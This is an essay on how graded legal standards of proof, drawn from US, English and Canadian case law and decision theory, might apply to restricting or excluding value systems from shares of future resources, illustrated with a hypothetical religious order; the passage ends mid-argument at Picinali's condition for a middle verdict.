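# Matching the Standard of Proof to the Severity of Restrictions on a Value System

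## What would it mean to apply standards of proof to a value system?

Courts require more proof for grave decisions than for minor ones. An American court can order someone to pay a debt if he probably owes it, but it can't imprison someone for theft just because he is probably guilty. The question is whether a society could follow the same practice when deciding which value systems may direct part of the resources of the long-term future, and on what terms. A value system is a set of aims and moral judgements that guides how its holder (a person, group or other agent) uses resources. Its share is the portion of future resources it may direct.

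In one hypothetical case, people are about to settle other star systems and have agreed to divide them among the claimants. One claimant is a religious order whose founding text says that anyone who leaves the faith should suffer without end. The settlers will have the technology to make this happen. Most members say the passage is an allegory, but two former members say the leaders mean it literally. The order has harmed nobody in the past sixty years, but it also lacked the means to inflict such suffering during that time. Should it get its star systems?

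Granting the claim may condemn a great many people to torture. Refusing it may deprive a harmless group of its future because of one ugly passage and two people with a grudge. The society could also grant the claim and send inspectors, or grant only part of it. If it requires the same proof to send an inspector as to take everything away, it will probably inspect too few groups or dispossess too many. This suggests that each restriction should have its own standard of proof. A tier is a restriction together with the standard of proof required to impose it.

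### Standards, burdens and errors

Ross's *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* defines a standard of proof as a rule for telling when the evidence is strong enough for a positive judgement, such as a verdict of guilty. Courts need such a rule because they have to decide each case one way or the other. For example, a child either stays with its parents or goes into care. The burden of proof is a separate rule that determines which side has to meet the standard. In a criminal trial that is the prosecution, so if the evidence falls short, the accused goes free without having proved anything.

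A criminal court can err by punishing an innocent person or by releasing a guilty one. With the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof makes wrongful convictions rarer and wrongful acquittals more common. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Ross reports that, in formal decision models, this ratio corresponds to requiring about 90 per cent confidence in guilt before convicting.

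Both errors have counterparts for value systems. A value system counts as abhorrent here if a society should deny it a share, and acceptable otherwise. Restricting an acceptable value system is a wrongful restriction, and the extreme case, taking away its whole share, is a wrongful exclusion. Leaving an abhorrent value system with a share is a wrongful inclusion.

American courts use three main standards of proof, though Clermont notes in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that they could have used a continuum. Two surveys asked judges to translate the three standards into percentages. For *Burdens of Proof* (1982), McCauliff sent a questionnaire to the whole federal bench, and between 170 and 175 judges gave a figure for each standard. The second survey, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), collected answers from 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences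 between 2007 and 2012.

| Standard | What it requires | Typical use | Average in McCauliff | Average in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (in England, the balance of probabilities) | The claim is more likely true than not | Ordinary civil suits | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | More than a preponderance, less than proof beyond reasonable doubt | Ending parental rights; fraud in many states | 75.0% | 73.4% |
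| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal conviction | 90.3% | 90.1% |

Courts choose among these standards according to what is at stake. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), for example, the US Supreme Court chose the middle standard for committing someone to a mental hospital.

The law states the standards in words, and the percentages are judges' private translations. Several judges told McCauliff that percentages mislead because the judgement is qualitative, and 21 judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 100 per cent, a level that hardly any real evidence could reach. Judge Richard Posner thought that numbers help in gambling and investment but are unlikely to help a jury. Still, a court has relied on numbers in at least one case. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* opens with a robbery in Washington, D.C., in which the only evidence against a juvenile was a witness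 who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeal court reversed the finding of guilt in 2004, partly because an earlier survey had shown that judges expect more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt a search for fool's gold.

Suppose a careful observer puts the probability that the religious order's values are abhorrent at about 0.6. That satisfies the preponderance standard, but it falls well short of clear and convincing evidence and even further short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Whether the same evidence supports a restriction therefore depends on which standard the society has attached to that restriction.

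Who bears the burden of proof matters at least as much as the standard. If those who want the restriction bear it, the order keeps everything unless they prove their case. If the order has to prove itself acceptable, it fails all three standards, because the probability that it is acceptable is 0.4. Even a group with a 0.8 probability of being acceptable would lose if it had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The natural parallel to criminal practice is to put the burden on whoever wants the restriction.

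### Why anyone expects the future to be shared

All this assumes that there will be shares. People might instead work out which values are best and use the future accordingly, in which case the order's claim would never come up.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt this. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value. Reaching one through widespread agreement would require most people to find the correct moral view, in considerable detail, and want to act on it. Much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any goal, and it may break down once people have plenty of both and pursue what they ultimately want. Forethought puts more hope in a minority, possibly as small as one person in a million, who find the correct view and then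 bargain with everyone else.

Ord (2015) had already described the mechanism in *Moral Trade*. Moral trade is trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals. Paul thinks that animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul gives up meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's moral views.

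On a cosmic scale the gains could be very large. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a fairly conventional good society while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, and each side gets nearly all that it could have hoped for. (The trick works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing.)

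The parties also don't have to like each other. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements with equal chances of winning sole control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to remove most of that suffering, even if most wild habitats are lost. If each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting for control has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care most about large animals and the diversity of species, so the welfarists could remove mainly the creatures the ecologists value least. This compromise might guarantee each side an outcome worth 60.

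### Whether these authors would keep anyone out

In Tomasik's account, power determines each side's share of a compromise, where power means the side's chance of winning if it fought on. He admits that this offends ordinary ideas of fairness and sees no way around it. He gives the example of Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves. A compromise with Joe would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because the opponents of slavery have nearly all the power to shape the future. The result does not depend on Joe's view being monstrous. If his side held half the power, the same method would presumably give it about half of what it wanted.

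So there is no moral test for taking part. The closest thing is a compromise Tomasik imagines between campaigners and a robotics company whose training method makes its robots consciously suffer. The campaigners want a ban, but the two sides agree that the company may use the method only where it shows an ethics committee a clear need. This is a form of supervision, with the burden of proof on the company. But it results from bargaining and covers only one practice, and Tomasik doesn't say how much proof the committee would require.

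Ord has no rule of exclusion either. He concedes that a moral trade could make the world worse in the view of people outside the trade, or worse according to the correct moral view, if there is one. He thinks it unlikely that either effect would outweigh the gains, partly because people's moral views probably at least cluster near the correct one. That may well hold on average, but it offers no reassurance about a view far outside the cluster. The safeguards he discusses, such as checking donation receipts or putting money in escrow, protect each party from being cheated, and they would work just as well for two parties with terrible aims.

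Forethought comes closest to addressing this question, with worries about both threats and restrictions. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless someone who cares about them hands over resources. If bad things weigh more than good ones, as many moral views hold, most of the future's value could be lost even if only a small fraction of resources went into carrying out threats. Forethought wants people to try hard to prevent this, even at some sacrifice, but doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented it would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Forethought also worries that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. And if only a few people hold power, the correct view is less likely to be represented among them.

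In the terms used above, the first is a fear of wrongful inclusion (at least where a group's values lead it to make such threats) and the second a fear of wrongful restriction. A standard of proof is a way to trade one against the other, but Forethought does not propose one or say how sure a society should be before it denies a value system a share. There seems to be no published proposal, from Forethought or anyone else, that grades the evidence needed for restricting or excluding value systems. The scheme that follows was constructed from legal practice and decision theory, and should not be given weight as anyone's considered position.

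### Four treatments

Four possible treatments are enough to work with, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. Full share. The value system directs everything that falls to it, and nobody oversees the use.
2. Supervised full share. It directs the same resources, but overseers monitor what its holders do and can stop them.
3. Supervised half share. It directs half of those resources under the same oversight, and the other half goes elsewhere.
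4. Total exclusion. It directs nothing.

The half is arbitrary, and a third or a tenth would serve as well.

If the order's values are acceptable, it should get a full share, and the other three options are wrongful restrictions of increasing severity. Under supervision, the order has to accept inspectors, and an overzealous one occasionally stops something harmless. With a half share, it also loses half its worlds. If its values are abhorrent, the ranking is reversed. A full share leaves the order unrestrained, supervision still allows whatever the overseers fail to catch, halving the share presumably reduces how much they miss, and only exclusion prevents all of it.

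It is unclear how much supervision would prevent, especially over long distances. Tomasik considers monitoring across a cluster of galaxies 110 million light years wide, where a report from the edge takes 55 million years to reach the centre, and asks what would stop the locals from destroying the inspectors. He suggests settling each region with a mixture of factions, so that the overseers live nearby and have power of their own. If that can't be done, the second and third treatments would add little to the first beyond formal procedures, and a society that chose either would be granting a full or half share without effective oversight.

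### The claim that needs proving

The statement "This value system is abhorrent" contains three claims. The first, about aims, is that the order really wants apostates to suffer forever and the passage is not an allegory. The second, about conduct, is that the order would make them suffer if it had star systems of its own. The third is that the aim is abhorrent, so a group that would act on it should not have the means to do so.

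The first two are matters of fact. Texts, testimony and past behaviour can all be evidence about them, and criminal courts settle similar questions every day. To convict someone of theft, as Ross explains, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt both that he took the property and that he intended to. But a trial concerns something that has already happened, whereas judging whether the order would act requires a forecast, possibly a very long-range one. Tomasik thinks that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first settlers leave, but also that it would be very hard to keep the goals of complex, changing minds fixed for billions of years. Even the best evidence about the order's present members may be of little use in predicting what whoever holds its worlds by then would do.

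The third part is a judgement of value. It looks easy for the order, since hardly anyone will defend endless torture, but it is much harder for the deep ecologists. They say openly what they want and would plainly carry it out, so the facts are not in dispute. The animal welfarists might still regard deliberately preserving so much suffering as an atrocity, and no further evidence would settle whether they are right. A prosecutor never has to prove that theft is wrong, because the legislature has already decided that. A society could likewise list the abhorrent aims in advance, leaving only the facts to be decided case by case. But it would then have to justify the list, and the majority may well include things that a minority rightly treasures.

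Even if we set aside the objection that values can't be proved at all, applying a standard of proof to them requires care. Forethought argues that if there is a correct moral view independent of what anyone thinks, it would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. If so, people's revulsion is a poor guide to whether a value system is wrong, and a society that relied on it might exclude the correct view.

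Splitting the claim into parts also shows that the whole can fall short of a standard that each part meets. Suppose the probability that the order means the passage literally is 0.75, the probability that it would act on the passage if it does is 0.8, and nobody doubts the third part. Each part alone roughly meets what judges understand by clear and convincing evidence, but the whole claim has a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is barely more than a preponderance. Ross notes a similar effect in civil suits, where having to establish several points can make it harder for the party bringing the case to win. The probability of abhorrence therefore has to mean the probability that all three parts are true. Otherwise a society could exclude a group on rather weak proof because each part looked strong on its own.

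It is less clear whether exclusion is more like a conviction or a precaution. Ross thinks it might be acceptable to quarantine people with only a 50 per cent chance of carrying a fatal and highly contagious disease, because quarantine manages a risk without blaming anyone, whereas a guilty verdict assigns blame and so needs evidence strong enough for the community to believe it. Excluding the order resembles both. The order has done nothing yet, and the case against it is a forecast of harm, as with the disease. But the society would also be declaring the order's values abhorrent, and an exclusion at the start of settlement, unlike a quarantine, might never end.

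## How does the law tie the amount of proof to what is at stake?

American judges have explained why graver decisions need more proof. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a twelve-year-old boy whom a New York judge had found, on a preponderance of the evidence, to have done something that would count as larceny in an adult. State law allowed this lower standard for children, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not. The court reasoned that an accused person may lose his liberty and is certain to bear the stigma of a conviction, so a society that values everyone's freedom and good name should not condemn him while there is reasonable doubt about his guilt.

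Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion explaining the purpose of a standard of proof. Because a court can never know for certain what happened, he reasoned, society has to decide how confident the court must be in each type of case. Harlan based that choice on how much harm each kind of error does. In a suit over money, a wrong verdict for one side is about as bad as a wrong verdict for the other, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, he thought it far worse to convict an innocent man than to let a guilty one go. He gave no formula for turning that comparison into a number.

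Nine years later Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, applied this reasoning to a case that fell between a debt dispute and a criminal trial. Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals since 1969. After the police arrested him for threatening his mother, she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. He admitted he was ill but denied he was dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

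Burger rejected both positions. A preponderance splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides, and he thought that unfair when a mistake would hurt the patient much more than the state. He also feared that a jury might commit someone over a few odd but harmless acts. Yet he gave several reasons for stopping short of the criminal standard:

- The state commits people to treat them, not to punish them.
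- Doctors and relatives keep watching the patient, so they can notice and correct a mistake.
- Freeing someone who is seriously ill harms that person too.
- Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is both ill and likely to be dangerous.

He settled on clear and convincing evidence as the minimum, and left states free to require more.

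Some of these reasons would also apply to the religious order, but they conflict. If the settlers exclude it, other claimants will take its star systems, so a mistake would be much harder to correct than one made in a hospital. That favours a higher standard than Burger's. But the case against the order is a forecast, probably at least as hard to prove as a patient's dangerousness. If nobody could ever meet the standard, the settlers would in effect have decided never to exclude anyone. Difficulty of proof alone is a poor reason to accept less proof, since hard-to-prove claims are no more likely to be true. The difficulty matters only because failing to act can also do great harm.

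In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court required the middle standard before a state can permanently end parental rights. New York had allowed its courts to do this on a preponderance of the evidence, which the Court held, by five votes to four, was too little. The majority weighed the parents' interest, the risk of error under the state's procedure and the state's interest in using that procedure. They thought that wrongly ending the parents' rights destroys a family, while wrongly leaving them in place probably keeps the child in an uneasy status quo. The dissenters replied that a child also has a great deal to lose from years without a stable home. Both sides accepted that the stakes matter, but they disagreed about how bad it is to leave parental rights in place wrongly.

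### One finding, two standards

These cases concern different decisions that depend on different facts. The Indian Child Welfare Act is a cleaner example because it requires the same finding for two decisions of unequal severity. Congress passed it in 1978 after concluding that public and private agencies had broken up an alarming number of Native American families, often without good reason. Its rules for custody cases are in the U.S. Code's *Indian Child Welfare* (2024) chapter.

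| Measure | What the court or agency must find | Standard in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency removal | Removal is necessary to prevent imminent physical harm to the child | None stated; state law applies |
| Foster care | Staying with the parent is likely to cause the child serious emotional or physical damage | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Ending parental rights | The same as for foster care | Beyond reasonable doubt |

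Judges in McCauliff's survey put the two standards at about 75 and 90 per cent. On those figures, a judge who is 80 per cent confident that the child is likely to suffer serious damage can order foster care but can't end the parents' rights. The case can return to court if stronger evidence turns up. A society would need the same structure to supervise a value system when the evidence was too weak to justify excluding it.

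The Act adds other safeguards to the standard of proof. Before making either order, the court must hear qualified expert witnesses, and the party seeking it must show that active efforts to keep the family together have failed. An emergency removal must end as soon as it is no longer needed to prevent the harm, and the officials must promptly begin a full custody case, hand the matter to the tribe or return the child. In the settlers' case, a comparable emergency power might let them delay the order's departure for a few months while they investigated.

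The court has to make a forecast, but it only has to find that the damage is likely, so the strict standard is easier to meet than it looks. If four faces of a die are red, you can be certain that red is likely on the next throw, although its probability is only two thirds. Similarly, a court can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that serious damage is likely while being much less sure that it will happen. This only partly answers Burger's worry about forecasts, because he doubted that a state could even prove that a patient was likely to be dangerous.

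The Act also responds to more than severity. For other children, *Santosky* requires only clear and convincing evidence before a state ends parental rights, though their parents lose just as much. Native American families were different because of the agencies' record of unwarranted removals and, arguably, the tribes' own stake in their children. A minority whose values the majority has repeatedly misjudged could claim extra protection on similar grounds. Under the U.S. Code, the Act's standards are also a minimum, and the court must apply any other state or federal law that gives the parents more protection.

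### The same confinement on weaker proof

Severity alone does not determine the standard of proof, as Jones's case shows. In September 1975 he tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. He pleaded not guilty by reason of insanity, the government did not contest the plea, and the court sent him to a mental hospital. After more than a year there, he unsuccessfully demanded either his release or a hearing like Addington's, requiring clear and convincing proof that he was ill and dangerous.

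The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Jones by five votes to four in *Jones v. United States* (1983). It held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit someone acquitted on grounds of insanity, even indefinitely and for longer than he could have spent in prison. The Court reasoned that because Jones had raised the insanity defence himself, there was less reason to fear that the finding of insanity was mistaken. An insanity acquittal in the District of Columbia also implied that he had committed the crime, so he was not being confined merely for being eccentric. And the verdict had already stigmatised him, so commitment would add little further stigma.

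The Court also warned that if automatic commitment required clear and convincing proof of insanity, legislatures would probably require defendants to meet the same standard to be acquitted on that ground. A rule meant to protect people like Jones would then make the insanity defence harder for them to use.

Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought that none of this excused the government from proving that Jones was currently ill and dangerous. He pointed out that Addington's history of assaults had not lowered the standard of proof in his case. In an earlier case, the Court had also given a convicted prisoner whose sentence was over the same protection as anyone else facing civil commitment. Brennan's argument about prediction would be the stronger one if District law had not entitled every acquittee to a court hearing within fifty days.

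That hearing took place before a judge, and the acquittee had the burden of proving that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous. Civil patients in the District had the same burden when they asked a court to release them. Similarly, a society could require strong proof to exclude a value system and still make its holders prove themselves acceptable before letting them back in. The strong standard would then protect them only when the society first decided whether to exclude them.

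Suppose a court had already convicted the order's leaders of torturing an apostate. Under the majority's reasoning in *Jones*, the settlers could restrict the order on weaker proof of its values, because they would not be acting on an ugly text alone. Brennan's objection would also apply, because the settlers need to know what the order would do next, and the conviction would show only what some leaders had done.

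### Judges who keep a single civil standard

English and Canadian judges have taken a different approach. In *Re B* [2008] UKHL 35, a teenage girl said that her stepfather had sexually abused her, and the trial judge could not decide whether it was true. The House of Lords had to decide what this meant for the younger children in the family. It held that a court in care proceedings must find the facts on the ordinary balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or its consequences, so an unproved suspicion could not justify taking the children away.

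Baroness Hale reasoned that a mistake in either direction can be terrible in these cases, because a court may break up a blameless family or leave a child with an abuser. Burger's argument does not really answer this. If the two errors are about equally bad, even Harlan's reasoning supports a preponderance standard. The settlers are in a similar position if a wrongful inclusion would lead to torture on a vast scale.

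Severity still counts in England, but mostly after the facts have been proved. The Children Act 1989 sets the same threshold for a supervision order, which leaves the child at home with help and oversight from the authorities, as for a care order, which allows them to remove the child. The standard of proof is also the same for both. Once the threshold facts are proved, the judge chooses between the orders by asking what the child's welfare requires.

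This method has a serious drawback for the settlers. In *Re B*, Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as binary, meaning that a court treats a fact as having happened if it meets the standard and as not having happened otherwise. With the probability of abhorrence at 0.6, the settlers would treat abhorrence as established when they chose a restriction, and would no longer count the remaining 0.4 in the order's favour.

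The Supreme Court of Canada reached much the same position in *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), in which a former pupil of a residential school sued over sexual assaults from decades earlier. The trial judge believed him, but an appeal court wanted closer scrutiny because the allegation was so serious. The Supreme Court restored the finding. It held that there is one civil standard of proof and that judges should examine the evidence carefully in every case. A special rule for serious allegations would imply that judges could be careless in other cases.

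The Lords accepted in *Re B* that English law makes exceptions for some proceedings that are civil in form but call for the criminal standard, such as those for the anti-social behaviour orders that courts then used to restrict people's conduct. So the English and American judges disagree less than the phrase "one civil standard" suggests.

### Higher standards, unlikely claims and careful scrutiny

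Older judgments are often unclear about whether a more serious allegation raises the standard of proof itself. In *Bater v. Bater* (1950), a divorce case about cruelty, Lord Justice Denning said that there were degrees of probability within the civil standard, and that a court would naturally require a higher degree for fraud than for negligence. If he meant this literally, fraud had a higher standard that was still called the civil standard, because a judge could think fraud 60 per cent likely and still have to reject it.

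The Australian rule comes from *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), in which a husband accused his wife of adultery. Justice Owen Dixon held that a civil court must be reasonably satisfied that a claim is true, and that whether it is satisfied depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely it is and how grave the consequences would be. He did not mean to create a third standard of proof, and the High Court of Australia later confirmed that the balance of probabilities applies throughout. But the considerations he listed work in quite different ways.

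An unlikely allegation needs stronger evidence even if the standard of proof stays the same. Suppose that, before hearing any evidence, a judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a driver was careless and a 1 per cent chance that he crashed on purpose. The evidence for each allegation is ten times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false. This evidence raises the probability of carelessness to about 91 per cent, but that of a deliberate crash to only about 9 per cent. To make a deliberate crash more likely than not, the evidence would have to be more than 99 times as likely if the allegation were true. Raising the standard to 90 per cent would raise that figure to 891.

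Serious allegations are not always unlikely. Baroness Hale gave the example of a body found with its throat cut and no weapon nearby, where murder is not at all improbable. Similarly, if the religious order has preached literal torture for centuries, the claim that it wants to torture apostates may be unsurprising.

Careful scrutiny can raise or lower the judge's confidence. The settlers might find that one of the two former members was only repeating what the other had told him, and lower their estimate from 0.6 to 0.5. Or they might find letters between the leaders and raise it to 0.8. It makes sense to investigate longer before a graver decision, but a thorough investigation does not determine how much confidence that decision requires.

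Separate tiers for the same claim require a higher standard of proof for more severe restrictions. If it is improbable that the order would torture apostates, it is equally improbable whether the settlers plan to send an inspector or take away every world. More scrutiny could justify a delay before exclusion, but once the investigation is over, the settlers must judge whether the same probability is sufficient for each restriction.

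### How criminal law grades by certainty

Every criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Teichman (2017), in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, argues that legislatures in effect create tiers of proof through the way they define offences. If a serious crime is hard to prove, they create a lesser one that is easier to prove and carries a smaller penalty. The prosecution must still prove the lesser crime beyond reasonable doubt, but it no longer has to prove the serious crime it suspects.

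Texas punishes drunk driving more severely than driving with an open container of alcohol, which is harmless in itself but easy to prove and often goes with drinking at the wheel. The container offence is a class C misdemeanour, while drunk driving is a class B misdemeanour that carries at least 72 hours in confinement. Federal corruption law has a similar pattern. Bribery carries up to fifteen years in prison but requires proof of an exchange of favours. An official who merely accepts an illegal gift faces at most two years.

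Teichman finds the same gradation in how the law punishes the stages of a crime. Possessing burglary tools is a misdemeanour in most American jurisdictions, and the possessor's intent may be quite unclear. An attempt reveals more of the person's intent, and in California it generally carries half the sentence for the completed offence. A completed crime leaves the least doubt about what the person was doing, and it carries the full penalty.

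Differences in blame offer another explanation for these patterns, since possessing a crowbar is less wicked than burgling a house. Teichman concedes that grading by blame and grading by certainty often give the same result. Offences like the open container are better evidence for his view, because the conduct would hardly deserve punishment if it did not suggest something worse.

Teichman also considers whether courts should grade punishment by the certainty of guilt. The legal scholar Henrik Lando argued that punishing the more certain case more heavily deters crime better. This argument fails because, taken alone, it implies that courts should punish only where the proof is strongest. Suppose that courts have ten years of prison to divide between two defendants, one whose guilt is 95 per cent certain and one whose guilt is 90 per cent certain. Teichman measures deterrence by the expected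 punishment of the guilty, which is 4.625 years if each defendant gets five years and 4.675 if the first gets seven and the second gets three. It rises further, to 4.75, if the first gets all ten years and the second goes free.

Teichman's stronger arguments concern people whom an all-or-nothing system doesn't deter. If a rich banker who works near the edge of the law is confident that prosecutors will never prove his intentions beyond reasonable doubt, even a very long sentence won't deter him, but a modest penalty on weaker proof might. Values, like intentions, are easy to hide, and a group that expects the settlers never to meet the standard of proof for exclusion has little reason to change its plans.

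The main objection is that a court may have to punish someone it knows to be innocent of the suspected wrong. A driver may be guilty of the open-container offence even if everyone agrees that he was sober and the bottle belonged to his passenger. That is worse than an ordinary wrongful conviction, in which the court at least believes the defendant guilty. Teichman proposes limiting these offences, for example by making possession of a crowbar a crime only when there is some criminal purpose. He also suggests that behaving like a burglar at three in the morning is itself a small wrong because it wastes police time, but that seems a weak reason to punish someone.

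### Changing the proof or changing the claim

The Indian Child Welfare Act varies the standard of proof for the same claim, while the offences that Teichman describes keep the standard fixed and vary the claim. A society could build its tiers for value systems either way. The following versions for the religious order are invented.

| Treatment | Same claim, rising standard | Same standard (beyond reasonable doubt), rising claim |
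|---|---|---|
| Supervised full share | The order's values are abhorrent, on a preponderance | Its founding text calls for endless suffering |
| Supervised half share | The same claim, by clear and convincing evidence | Its leaders also mean the passage literally |
| Total exclusion | The same claim, beyond reasonable doubt | Its leaders have also begun preparing to act on it |

The order would get a supervised full share under both. A probability of 0.6 meets the preponderance standard but not the next higher one. Likewise, the 0.75 probability that the leaders mean the text literally falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, though nobody disputes the text itself.

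Other groups would fare very differently under the two schemes. Suppose a sect has a gentle scripture, but its private messages make it 80 per cent likely that it plans atrocities. With a rising standard it would lose half its share, but with a rising claim it would not even be supervised, because its scripture contains nothing objectionable. Suppose a church has a cruel passage in its scripture that no member has believed for centuries, so the probability of abhorrence is only 2 per cent. It would keep an unsupervised share with a rising standard but receive inspectors with a rising claim. This is the sober driver's problem again, though inspection is much milder than a criminal record.

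*Jones* differs from *Addington* in both the standard of proof, which was lower, and what had to be proved, which may be why it is hard to place on a scale of severity. In *Addington* the state had to show that a man was ill and dangerous at the time of the hearing. The finding against Jones was that he had committed a crime because of mental illness, and the Court allowed Congress to infer present danger from that.

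Changing the claim would let the settlers list the relevant facts in advance, and an inspector or judge could check them without deciding how abhorrent a doctrine is. Claimants would also know what to avoid. For this reason, Teichman expects possession of burglary tools, for example, to become a more reliable sign of guilt over time. Innocent people learn not to carry crowbars, so those who still do are mostly burglars.

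This probably wouldn't work with scripture. A burglar needs his tools, but a group that wants to torture apostates doesn't need a passage calling for it, and could delete that passage before applying for a share. A harmless church might refuse to alter a text it considers sacred. Over time, the settlers could end up inspecting mainly honest or devout groups.

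## How do the costs of error set a threshold for each restriction?

If the settlers keep the claim fixed and vary the standard of proof, they have to decide how strict each standard should be. Harlan offered no formula for this, but the legal scholar John Kaplan had published one in 1968, two years before *Winship*. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) explains that under Kaplan's formula, a jury should convict if the expected cost of freeing a guilty person is greater than the expected cost of convicting an innocent one. An expected cost is the size of a cost multiplied by its probability.

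### One restriction and one threshold

Suppose the settlers can only leave the religious order alone or restrict it in one particular way. Let p be the probability that its values are abhorrent. If they are acceptable, the restriction does harm that the settlers could have avoided. Call this added loss C. If they are abhorrent, the restriction prevents harm. Call this avoided loss B. The restriction then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and an expected benefit of p × B, so it is worth imposing when

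p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability of abhorrence at which the harsher treatment becomes better than the milder one. If C and B are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which fits Harlan's view of lawsuits over money. If C is three times B, the threshold is 0.75, roughly what judges mean by clear and convincing evidence. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

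Kaplan's rule works only if someone can put numbers on the losses and compare one person's loss with another's. But it doesn't presuppose utilitarianism, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out.

Kaplan counted only the losses from wrong verdicts, and several later writers objected that correct verdicts have values too. Including those values can make a real difference, as Smith's figures in *Blame, Punishment and Intermediate Options* show. Higher numbers are better in those figures.

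| Verdict | Defendant is guilty | Defendant is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Acquit | −5 | 0 |
| Convict | 5 | −100 |

If we count only the errors, a wrongful conviction is twenty times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold would be 20/21, or about 0.95. But convicting a guilty person also has a value of 5, so the full difference between convicting and acquitting him is 10. For an innocent person the difference is 100, so the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.909. C and B should always be the difference between what happens with the restriction and what happens without it.

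Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that correct verdicts should be assigned no cost because they give the defendant what he deserves. He sets the cost of a wrongful acquittal at 1 and the cost of a wrongful conviction at s, which grows with the severity of the punishment. The threshold is then s / (s + 1). If every three years in prison add one unit of severity, the threshold is about 0.91 for a thirty-year murder sentence and about 0.57 for the four-year Dutch maximum for shoplifting. It never falls below one half, because Günther thinks undeserved punishment is always worse than undeserved freedom.

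This would give the settlers a ready-made scale on which harsher restrictions need more proof. But Günther derives this scale by ignoring any crimes an acquitted person might later commit, arguing that a trial should only do justice in the case before it. The settlers can't ignore future harm, since preventing it is their whole reason for restricting anyone.

Even the ten-to-one ratio is open to dispute once future harm counts. In *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?* (Picinali, 2018), a consequentialist character attacks the ratio with an estimate by the philosopher Larry Laudan. Laudan calculated that, in trials for violent crime, each wrongful acquittal allows more than 36 further crimes, about seven of them violent. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal must therefore think it as bad as about seventy violent crimes, which the character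 finds preposterous. A six-to-one ratio would lower the threshold to about 0.86. Critics have attacked Laudan's estimate, and it may well be too high, but the calculation would still have to include a lower one.

Laudan wanted courts to convict repeat offenders on clear and convincing evidence, because freeing them does more harm. Koppl raises a different problem, which is that a criminal record also makes guilt more probable before the court hears any other evidence. If a jury starts with a 0.8 probability of guilt and the standard is 0.7, it can convict even when the rest of the evidence points towards innocence. The settlers would face the same problem with a group that had a violent past. Its history could raise both B and p, and counting it twice is legitimate if it bears on both. But the settlers might then exclude the group largely on its reputation, even after an inquiry that went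 mildly in its favour.

### Adding a middle option

Smith introduces middle options with the example of a journey to work. He prefers to walk through the park when it is dry and take the subway when it rains. Walking through the city is less pleasant than walking through the park but offers some shelter. He scores the park at 6 if it stays dry and −2 if it rains, the city at 4 and 1, and the subway at 2 either way. With a 60 per cent chance of rain, the city has an expected score of 2.2, the subway 2 and the park 1.2. Smith should therefore walk through the city, although he knows that one of the other routes will turn out to have been better.

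The threshold formula applies to each step. Moving from the park to the city loses 2 if it is dry and gains 3 if it rains, so the city is better than the park once the chance of rain exceeds 0.4. By the same method, the subway becomes better than the city once the chance exceeds about 0.67.

Smith then adds a third verdict to the criminal trial, worth 1 if the defendant is guilty and −50 if he is innocent.

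| Step | Added loss if innocent (C) | Gain if guilty (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From acquittal to the middle verdict | 50 | 6 | 50/56 ≈ 0.893 |
| From the middle verdict to conviction | 50 | 4 | 50/54 ≈ 0.926 |

The middle verdict is best when the probability of guilt lies between these two thresholds. (Smith doubts that courts should adopt such a verdict, because people don't blame each other by halves, but he accepts the arithmetic.)

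Picinali (2022), in *Justice in-between*, worked out when a middle verdict has a range like this. If C₁ and B₁ belong to the step up from acquittal, and C₂ and B₂ to the step from there to conviction, his superiority condition is

C₂ / C₁ > B₂ / B₁.

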